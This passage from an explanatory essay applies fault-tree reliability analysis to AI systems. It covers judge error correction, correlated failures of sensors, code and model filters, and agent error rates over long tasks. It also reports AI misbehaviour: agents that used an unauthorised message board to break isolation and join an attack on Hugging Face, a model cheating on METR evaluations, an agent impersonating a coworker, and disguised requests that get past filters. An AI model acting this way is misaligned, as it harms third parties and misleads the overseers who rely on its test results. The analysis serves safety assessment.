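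Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is, and this measure also comes out low when the replies are all of similar quality. But the psychiatrists differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If a company counted every reply scored below 3 as a failure, its failure rate could depend heavily on which psychiatrist it hired. Averaging the scores would give a single number, but that number might not match any psychiatrist's clinical judgement.

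Raters may also lack a fact that determines whether an answer is harmful. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) defines the safety of advice by what could happen to a given user who acts on it, considering their circumstances. For example, advice to fast for a day is harmless for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. A rater who sees only the question and answer can't tell whether the user takes insulin.

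Unlike a conflict of values, uncertainty about the user fits naturally into Zhao's formula for the probability of failure. If one in 200 people who ask about fasting takes insulin (an invented figure), an answer that ignores insulin is dangerous for 0.5 per cent of them. The engineer can use 0.005 for that answer instead of making raters choose between 0 and 1. To estimate that figure, the company has to know who its users are, which it can't learn by hiring more raters.

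### How accurate are model judges?

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, did this for four openly available judges, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. They then had another model rewrite the answers in different styles, including as stories. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels agreed with all of them, but the judges' results often changed:

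| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed when told as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

Each of the 50 answers counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. HarmBench's increase is harder to dismiss, because the judge missed 12 more harmful answers after a change that made no difference to the human rater. An assessor who used this judge to compare two models could wrongly conclude that the one with the more literary style was safer.

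Jailbreak tests can be even harder to grade. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked thousands of answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and found most of them harmless. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset. Judges should do better on ordinary conversations, because this sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged. All the answers came from fairly small open models.

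Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. On some kinds of request in that study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Zhao notes that someone has to compare the judges' verdicts with cases that people have checked carefully to reveal a bias the judges share.

### How judge errors distort a rare failure rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong failure rate when harm is rare. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a model's outputs are harmful, and that a judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The share of outputs it flags is:

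observed rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-flag rate × (1 − true rate))

(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.999) = 0.01089

The observed rate is about 1.09 per cent, eleven times the true rate. Only about one flagged output in twelve is harmful. If an engineer used the observed rate in a fault tree, every combination of causes that included a harmful output from the model would look eleven times as likely as it is. The company might then spend money on the model when spending it elsewhere would have prevented more harm.

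Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

(0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Assessors estimate the catch rate and false-flag rate from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled.

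The correction gives the true figure here because the example assumes the company knows both rates exactly. Suppose instead that it knows only that the false-flag rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent. At 0.9 per cent, the corrected rate is about 0.21 per cent, twice the true figure. At 1.1 per cent, it is about −0.01 per cent, which is impossible. The company could then report only that between 0 and 0.21 per cent of the outputs are harmful.

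The same uncertainty hardly matters when harm is common:

| True harm rate | Observed rate | Corrected rate if the false-flag rate is 0.9–1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.9% to 10.1% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 0.89% to 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | below zero to 0.21% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | below zero to 0.12% |

Narrowing the range takes a lot of human work. To estimate a false-flag rate of 1 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless outputs. Real calibration sets can be far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. That is a false-flag rate of about 3 per cent, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly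 be anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent. The researchers rightly included this uncertainty in their results, but no such calculation could establish a rate of 0.1 per cent from so few pairs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the catch rate is only slightly higher than the false-flag rate, because the formula then divides by a small number. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula for failure rates and assumes the judge does better than random guessing. Some judges in the jailbreak study barely met that condition.

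A company that reuses a calibration set for a new model also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the old and new models. Suppose that a new version halves the true harm rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. With the same judge, the observed rate falls only from 1.09 to 1.04 per cent. If the new version's style also raises the false-flag rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the observed rate rises to 1.14 per cent, which is higher than the old version's even though the true harm rate has halved.

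A false-flag rate of 1 per cent may be too pessimistic for ordinary conversations, most of which contain nothing suspicious. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, a model grader flagged harassment in 63 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. Even if every flag was wrong, the grader's false-flag rate for harassment would be about 0.06 per cent. But this rate alone isn't enough to tell whether most of the flags were correct.

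### Checking a sample

People can get much closer to the true rate by checking the outputs that the judge flags. Suppose the judge in the worked example grades 100,000 outputs. It flags about 1,089, and people who read them all find 90 harmful. The company then knows that the harm rate is at least about 0.09 per cent, without needing to know the false-flag rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a similar correction, multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people consider harmful.

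The judge has missed ten harmful outputs among the 98,911 it passed. If people read a random 3,000 of these, they will probably find none, which would support an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the share of passed outputs that are harmful. The overall rate of harmful outputs is then between 0.09 and 0.19 per cent, apart from chance variation in the 90. People have then read about 4,100 outputs, roughly a ninth of the number needed to measure the false-flag rate precisely. For a much rarer harm, they would spend most of this work searching for missed cases.

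This method corrects the judge's errors but not those of the people who check its work. If they all miss the same kind of harm, the corrected rate will leave it out too. If they disagree about values, the corrected rate is the rate at which this particular group would call an output harmful, and it may not apply to other groups even if the labels are called "ground truth".

### Narrower definitions and separate rates

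Defining failure more narrowly reduces disagreement. Two pharmacists might disagree about whether an answer is "harmful medical advice" but would nearly always agree on whether it recommends more than the maximum daily dose on the label. The company would still need other events in its fault tree for dangerous advice that doesn't mention a dose, even though that is harder to measure.

Keeping only the cases that judges handle well carries a similar risk. In the jailbreak study, restricting the test to 41 easier kinds of request raised the judges' average accuracy to 70 per cent. That is still poor, even though the researchers used the judges' results to choose those kinds of request. Leaving a harm out of a test because it is hard to judge also doesn't make it less frequent.

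Where people disagree about values, giving a separate rate for each standard is more informative. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues for keeping disagreement about harm as information instead of averaging it away. Under a majority vote, a reply that 45 per cent of people consider unsafe counts as completely safe. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. They don't claim that age or ethnicity caused the differences, and some of their examples rest on a single conversation.

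A company could define one top event as "a reply that our safety experts would call unsafe" and another as "a reply that at least a quarter of users would call unsafe". Two people could then agree on whether either event had happened, even if they disagreed about whether the reply was harmful. This differs from weighting failures by severity, because people who disagree about whether a reply is harmful at all have no shared scale for grading it.

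To assess outputs against several standards at scale, the company needs a judge that can apply each one. Alloula and colleagues tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, would follow a changed policy. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information on sensitive subjects as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15 per cent of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5 per cent did. Judges also did about as well on the original policy when they weren't shown it, which suggests that they mostly relied on what they had learned in training.

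Most of the judges correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could follow some unfamiliar rules. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, though still too few. A company should therefore check a judge against human labels for each standard before relying on it. Otherwise, the company may report rates for two standards that both mostly reflect the one the judge learned in training.

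The engineer can then calculate the probability of the top event once for each standard and report the range. Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't shrink as the company collects more data. If the risk stays below the limit even under the strictest standard that anyone involved defends, the company can make a decision without settling the dispute. If only the most lenient standard gives an acceptable result, someone has to choose a standard and take responsibility for it.

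### Harms that someone can check

How far these remedies help depends on whether a harm leaves evidence that someone can check:

| Possible harm | What someone can check | What would settle the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing private account details | The answer against the account records | Automatic comparison, with people checking a sample for disguised disclosures |
| Writing malicious code | What the code does on an isolated computer | Running a random sample of outputs |
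| Recommending a dangerous dose | The dose against medical references, but often not the patient's condition | Pharmacists' reviews combined with data on who asks |
| Replying badly to a suicidal person | What happens to the person later, which the company rarely learns | Long-term studies comparing different kinds of reply |
| Producing insulting or biased text | Whether the text breaks a stated standard | Independent panels that get similar rates from the same standard |

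Account details in an output are the closest equivalent to a pedestrian in an image, because raters may make mistakes but the records show whether the details belonged to another customer. For malicious code, a test can show whether the program works, but not always whether the user had permission to attack the target.

Which reply would help a suicidal person is a matter of fact, but a rater can't determine it from the text. Long-term studies could show whether one psychiatrist's approach leads to better outcomes than another's. They would have to be large, because the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers could compare only replies they had good reason to consider safe. Until such studies exist, the company can report a separate rate of harmful replies under each clinical standard, but it can't show which rate best predicts harm to patients.

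Instructions for a chemical weapon fall in between. Specialists can compare an answer with known methods, but nobody should test it by making the weapon. They may disagree on how much a missing step would hold someone back. A developer could give the same answers to several specialists, keep their verdicts separate and publish how often they agreed. Further checking might resolve disagreements about the chemistry, but those about what an attacker could work out alone would have to stay in the range.

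Even when everyone knows the context, there may be no further fact that settles whether an output is insulting or biased. A company can still test whether its policy is precise enough for a fault tree by giving the policy and the same random sample of outputs to two independent panels. If the failure rates they report are within a factor of two of each other, an engineer could reasonably use that range. If one rate is ten times the other, the company would need to rewrite the policy or split it into separate standards before assigning the event a probability.

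## Are the failures independent?

Most of the safety in a fault tree comes from multiplying the probabilities of basic events at AND gates. In the small tree for a car that fails to brake, adding a radar to the camera cut the missed vehicles from one in 100 to one in 100,000. That figure is correct only if the radar is no more likely to miss a vehicle when the camera has missed it.

### What BMW gains from three sensors

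Werling and colleagues illustrate the gain with pedestrians, using the same two-out-of-three rule and the same sensor results as for the blocked lane: 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters. The failure probabilities are again about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the car fails to brake if any two sensors miss, so:

P(failure) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The first three terms each include the case in which all the sensors miss, so the last term corrects for the overcounting. Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to get an estimate this low by testing the whole car. Testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth of the data.

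The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which 1,000 encounters can't confirm. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in those encounters, we could only conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that two of them miss together in fewer than about 3 encounters in 1,000. That limit is about 270 times the calculated figure.

Werling and colleagues assume only in a first analysis that camera, radar and lidar fail independently, because the sensors work on different physical principles. They then look for conditions that could make the sensors fail together. Specialists would normally drop a condition that affects a sensor only weakly, but they keep it if it affects several sensors at once.

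Next, they add these conditions to their Bayesian network. For the partly blocked lane, arrows run from the stopped vehicle's angle, its position in the lane and the car's own speed to all three sensors. The sensors' failures then have to be independent only among encounters with the same angle, position and speed, which is much easier to defend. Where the engineers have enough data, they measure how often conditions occur together. Otherwise, they rely on what they know about the causes. For example, BMW's customer cars can record whether the stopped vehicle is a car or a lorry but not its weight, so the network links weight to vehicle type and takes the weights from another source.

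The same analysis covers a backup that fails for the same reason as the part it backs up. A car that loses control of its steering is supposed to brake to a stop, but if a slippery road caused the loss of control, it also makes braking less effective. The method's weakness is that engineers can include only the shared causes they think of.

### The cost of a small correlation

Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability p. If the correlation between their failures is ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together, then:

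P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000, independence gives a joint failure of one in a million. A correlation of 0.1 gives:

0.000001 + (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0001

They fail together about once in 10,000 times, or 100 times as often. The effect is much smaller for safeguards that fail often:

| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails once in 10 | Both fail, if each fails once in 1,000 |
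|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2,000 |

Correlations of this size can have ordinary causes. Suppose two sensors miss vehicles only in heavy spray, which affects one encounter in 100. In spray, each sensor misses one vehicle in ten, independently of the other. Each sensor then misses one vehicle in 1,000 overall, and both miss the same vehicle in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of encounters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. An engineer who had only the overall miss rates and multiplied them would get a joint miss rate 100 times too low. An engineer who knew about the spray could avoid this error by giving it its own event in the tree.

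### Rain on the motorway

Oboril and colleagues write that perception errors and dangerous situations "can be considered as independent", which lets them multiply the two in their collision formula. Heavy rain could increase both, by hiding vehicles from the sensors and by making the traffic ahead brake more often.

Suppose that it rains heavily for 5 per cent of driving time, and that during this rain severe misses are 20 times as frequent as in dry weather and half of all situations are dangerous. If the overall averages stay the same as in the motorway study, the true collision rate is about 1.7 times the calculated one. These figures are invented, but the error has an upper limit whatever the real ones are. Situations in that study were dangerous 19.9 per cent of the time, so if every severe miss happened in a dangerous situation, collisions would be about five times as frequent as the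 formula predicts.

A fivefold error would matter to a carmaker, but it is much smaller than the hundredfold error for two rare failures. Oboril and colleagues could also reduce it without changing their method. Their model already has separate branches for different speeds, and they advise checking that the data cover all the relevant weather. If they added a branch for heavy rain, the two events would have to be independent only within that branch. However, each branch would then have less data, a drawback they point out for any finer division.

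### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having several teams write the same program. The system would run all the versions and accept the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Working from the same specification without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

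Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others and programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, there were 429 cases in which two or more programs failed at once, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

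Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, averaged over all 17,296 possible trios. Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that the technique is useful. But by their figures, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times if failures were independent. Voting cut failures by a factor of about three, while an engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have expected a factor of more than a thousand. Most trios never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times on average, because two or more members shared a mistake and outvoted any member that was right.

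Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. For any two programs, they calculated the number of shared failures to expect if the failures were unrelated:

expected shared failures = (failures of A × failures of B) ÷ number of tests

If two programs fail independently, and one fails 6 of 30 tests while the other fails 5, they should share about one failure. On average, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, rising to 72 per cent for inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if failures were independent. That share was only 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model.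 Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference.

The failures overlap partly because some tests are harder than others, which the formula does not account for. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by analysing the extreme inputs separately. But an engineer who multiplies two failure rates will get the same error whatever causes the overlap.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

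Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

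These percentages can't go into a fault tree, because they are conditional on both models being wrong, and an AND gate needs the probability that both are wrong. Raw agreement doesn't provide it either. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, half of the possible excess over chance, then both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, more than five times the rate expected if they were independent.

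*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure built on this principle that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

This trend may not hold for every task. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failure patterns were less like those of other models. The studies differ in their tasks and in what they count as a shared mistake, and the multiple-choice results come from models that are more than a year old. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that a more capable pair of models will be either more or less independent than a weaker pair.

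Newer results still show a lot of overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have left all of them wrong on only about 0.003 per cent. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the questions that all 15 got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a similar result for older models, with all 37 failing on 160 of about 12,000 questions.

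### A model and its filters

A chatbot may have three layers of protection against harmful requests: an input filter that screens the request, a model trained to refuse, and an output filter that screens the answer. A harmful answer reaches the user only if all three fail, so the three failures belong under an AND gate. If each layer fails on one harmful request in 100, independently of the others, one harmful request in a million gets a harmful answer.

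Now suppose that one harmful request in 1,000 uses a style that gets past each layer half the time, perhaps because all three learned mainly from plainly worded examples. Those requests alone give a joint failure probability of:

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000125

That is one in 8,000 instead of one in a million. Each layer could still fail on only one request in 100 overall, so a company that tested the layers separately would not notice the problem.

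McDermid and colleagues suggest that traditional engineering's ideas about shared failures could help in assessing such guardrails. Besides common-cause failures, they describe systems that fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. Both problems could affect filters. Two filters adapted from the same open model may share its blind spots, and even filters built on unrelated models may fail together if their developers trained them on a policy that leaves out some kind of harm.

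Buying each layer from a different company is weak evidence that the layers fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public text, adapt common base models and test against the same benchmarks. Safeguards that look different may also work in similar ways. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse, but later work found that the two methods had much the same effect.

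The output filter may fail on different cases from the input filter, since it reads the answer and may never see the disguise in the request. But a disguise can carry over into the answer. If a user asks for a story, the answer will be a story too, and in tests by Eiras and colleagues, some judges missed more of the harmful answers when those answers were told as stories. An attacker who looks for requests that pass every layer will also make joint failures more common than they are among ordinary requests.

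The studies of exam questions and code are good evidence that an engineer shouldn't multiply the three failure rates without checking that the failures are independent. They don't provide a correlation to use instead, because they didn't test a model together with its own filters. Ordinary code that blocks large refunds is more likely to fail independently, because it doesn't interpret language and so clever wording has no effect on it.

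### Copies of one model

Running more copies of the same model adds even less protection, as an incident in July 2026 showed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI ran some 1,200 agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents communicated through an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

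The number 700 does not prove dependence by itself, because about 700 agents would also have joined if each had decided separately with a 58 per cent chance of joining. But nobody would run a test with agents they expected to attack another company more than half the time. Suppose earlier tests had put the chance at one in 1,000 per agent. If the agents were independent, the company would expect one or two of the 1,200 to misbehave, and the chance of ten or more doing so would be less than one in 100,000. At that rate, hundreds misbehaving at once is plausible only if something affected them together.

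We can't tell from the incident how much of that came from the agents' shared training and how much from their communication. Truly isolated copies might have behaved differently, and about 500 agents did not join. An engineer should still not treat separate environments as proof of independent failures. A fault tree that relied on one copy to stop another would need evidence that the two would not both join in. When estimating a failure rate, the engineer should count the attack as one event for the whole group, because counting it as 700 independent failures would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

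### Testing the layers together

For a chatbot with two filters, a developer could measure the dependence directly. Testers would send the same harmful requests to every layer, with the filters recording their verdicts but not blocking anything. They would then follow the failures through the system. An invented example with 100,000 harmful requests might go as follows:

| Step | Requests left | Share that got through |
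|---|---|---|
| The model gives a harmful answer | 1,000 | 1% |
| The input filter had also missed the request | 150 | 15% |
| The output filter also misses the answer | 30 | 20% |

If the input filter misses 1 per cent of all harmful requests and fails independently of the model, it should have missed about 10 of the 1,000 that the model answered. It missed 150, so the two layers tend to fail on the same requests. The joint failure rate is 30 in 100,000, or 0.0003, which is 300 times the rate expected if three layers each failed independently 1 per cent of the time. The engineer can put 0.0003 in the tree as a single basic event, without assuming that any of the layers are independent. Chance variation alone would put the true rate between about 0.0002 and 0.0004.

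The testers should also report the joint rate separately for each language, subject and kind of disguise. If the layers fail independently within each group, the engineer can calculate the joint rate for a different mix of requests, as BMW does with angles and speeds. If they don't, the layers share a weakness that the testers haven't found.

It would help to know whether a request is hard for all models or only for this combination. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two for exam questions by using the other models in the test to estimate how often two wrong models would choose the same answer anyway. Testers could make a similar comparison using filters from other developers. If replacing a filter sharply reduced the joint failures, the company would have good reason to pay for the replacement. If every filter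 missed the same requests, the company would do better to look for a different kind of safeguard.

Joint testing loses much of the reduction in test requests that made separate testing attractive. The testers would need about 3 million requests without a joint failure to support the joint failure rate of one in a million that multiplication seemed to give, by the same arithmetic as in Zhao's billing example. They would also have to repeat the test with people who know about all three layers and are trying to get past them.

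## Does a measured rate hold for agents and after deployment?

Testing a chatbot's layers together gives a failure rate for single requests. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one assignment, using tools that change files, accounts or bank balances. An engineer can use a measured rate for the agent in a fault tree only if the rate holds for assignments as long as the ones customers give the agent, and still holds after testing ends.

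### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs an error, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same two assumptions to calculate how many steps H an agent can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

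H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps, but a 99 per cent chance of completing only 10. Raising the accuracy to 99.99 per cent makes both step counts ten times larger.

The researchers offer this formula as an illustration, and their experiment contradicts it. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a set share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem.

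Earlier mistakes had no effect on models that reason in text before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Because the effect differs between models, an engineer can't assume that steps are independent, but can test whether one error makes the next more likely for a particular model.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work. The time horizon would then be a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

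Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a half-life of 59 minutes, so the constant-rate model predicts an 80 per cent success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. A constant rate would be convenient for a fault tree because an engineer could apply Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, about 0.012 failures per minute of human work, to a task of any length.

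Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the failure rate changes:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

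The change matters most at the high success rates that safety engineers need. An agent with a time horizon of one hour would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of 52 seconds if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if κ were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but its task length for 99 per cent success is about 20 times longer. Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain", and a limit of one failure in a million lies much further along the same disputed part of the curve.

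Such curves also probably can't show how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant failure rate of 0.01 per minute, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 0.1. The average rate starts at 0.055. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the tasks still running are easy and the average has dropped to about 0.016, even though the rate for each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

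Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (a different author from the Zhao of the billing example), proves that METR's type of curve can never rule out a rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two effects. If the failure rate within a task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, then:

P(two runs of length t both succeed) = P(one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds)

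If the rate is constant, k is 1, and an agent should succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run at a two-hour task. If k is 2, the equivalent single task is 85 minutes long. Repeated runs that agree more than a constant rate predicts are therefore a sign that the rate rises.

In METR's earlier data, runs launched at different times suggest a rising rate for all five leading models. In a later release, they suggest one for three of the five models for which this comparison is possible. But when Ruiqi Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models in that release. Neither release contains clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The analysis assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Even a rising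 rate might mean only that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people.

Nobody can yet convert an agent's failure rate on hour-long tasks into a rate for day-long ones. An engineer would do better to test the agent on assignments of the length the product will handle, and enter a failure probability per assignment in the fault tree.

### Errors that agents repair

In the 1,000-step example, an agent that fixed half of its errors in time would raise its chance of success from 37 to 61 per cent, and one that fixed nine in ten would raise it to 90 per cent.

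Published recovery rates vary widely, partly because they have different denominators. *GTAGym* (2026) reports that agents on video-game tasks recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (32 per cent) within ten decisions. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 19 per cent of its faulty steps. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) covers only successful runs on 36 tasks. In 39 to 44 per cent of those runs, the agent had made an error and repaired it.

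*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from failed runs instead. The researchers put six agents back into their own unfinished work, 0 to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 25.5 per cent of tasks in at least one of three tries. It completed 85 per cent of a related set of tasks when it started afresh. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent will repair its next mistake, because the failed runs leave out every error that an agent had already repaired and the successful runs leave out every error that proved fatal.

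Such rates can even fall as an agent improves. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) points out that an agent that makes fewer mistakes may be left with the harder ones. For a fairer comparison, the paper also inserts the same error at the same point in a task and allows the same number of remaining steps.

Agents more consistently do better when something alerts them to a problem. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected attempt to build on an invalid site. They had more trouble with preparation and small details when no error message prompted them. Many real mistakes give no such warning. Hu and colleagues found a median delay of 17 steps before an error became evident. In 60 per cent of the failures where an error did become evident, the first evidence came at the final step.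 Recognising the error helped only slightly, with agents completing the task in 15.6 per cent of runs where they recognised it and 12.2 per cent of runs where they didn't.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error. This last result is less surprising because the sample included only failed runs, and a run with a successful repair would be less likely to fail.

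Some errors also persist after the run ends. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account name. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

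In a fault tree, an engineer can represent repair with an AND gate that joins "the agent makes the error" to "nobody corrects it before it does harm". The probability of the second event should be higher for silent errors than for errors that produce a message. The engineer should set this probability to 1 for an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending money to a stranger.

### When an agent cheats

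After an assignment, someone has to decide whether the agent succeeded. METR (2026) found this difficult in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that tried to cheat on some of the tasks. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column below shows each result as a failure rate under Ord's constant-rate model, only to illustrate how the choice of calculation could affect a fault tree.

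| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied failure rate on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 6% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 1% |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range | below 0.3% |

The highest and lowest failure rates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the agent's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest horizon puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

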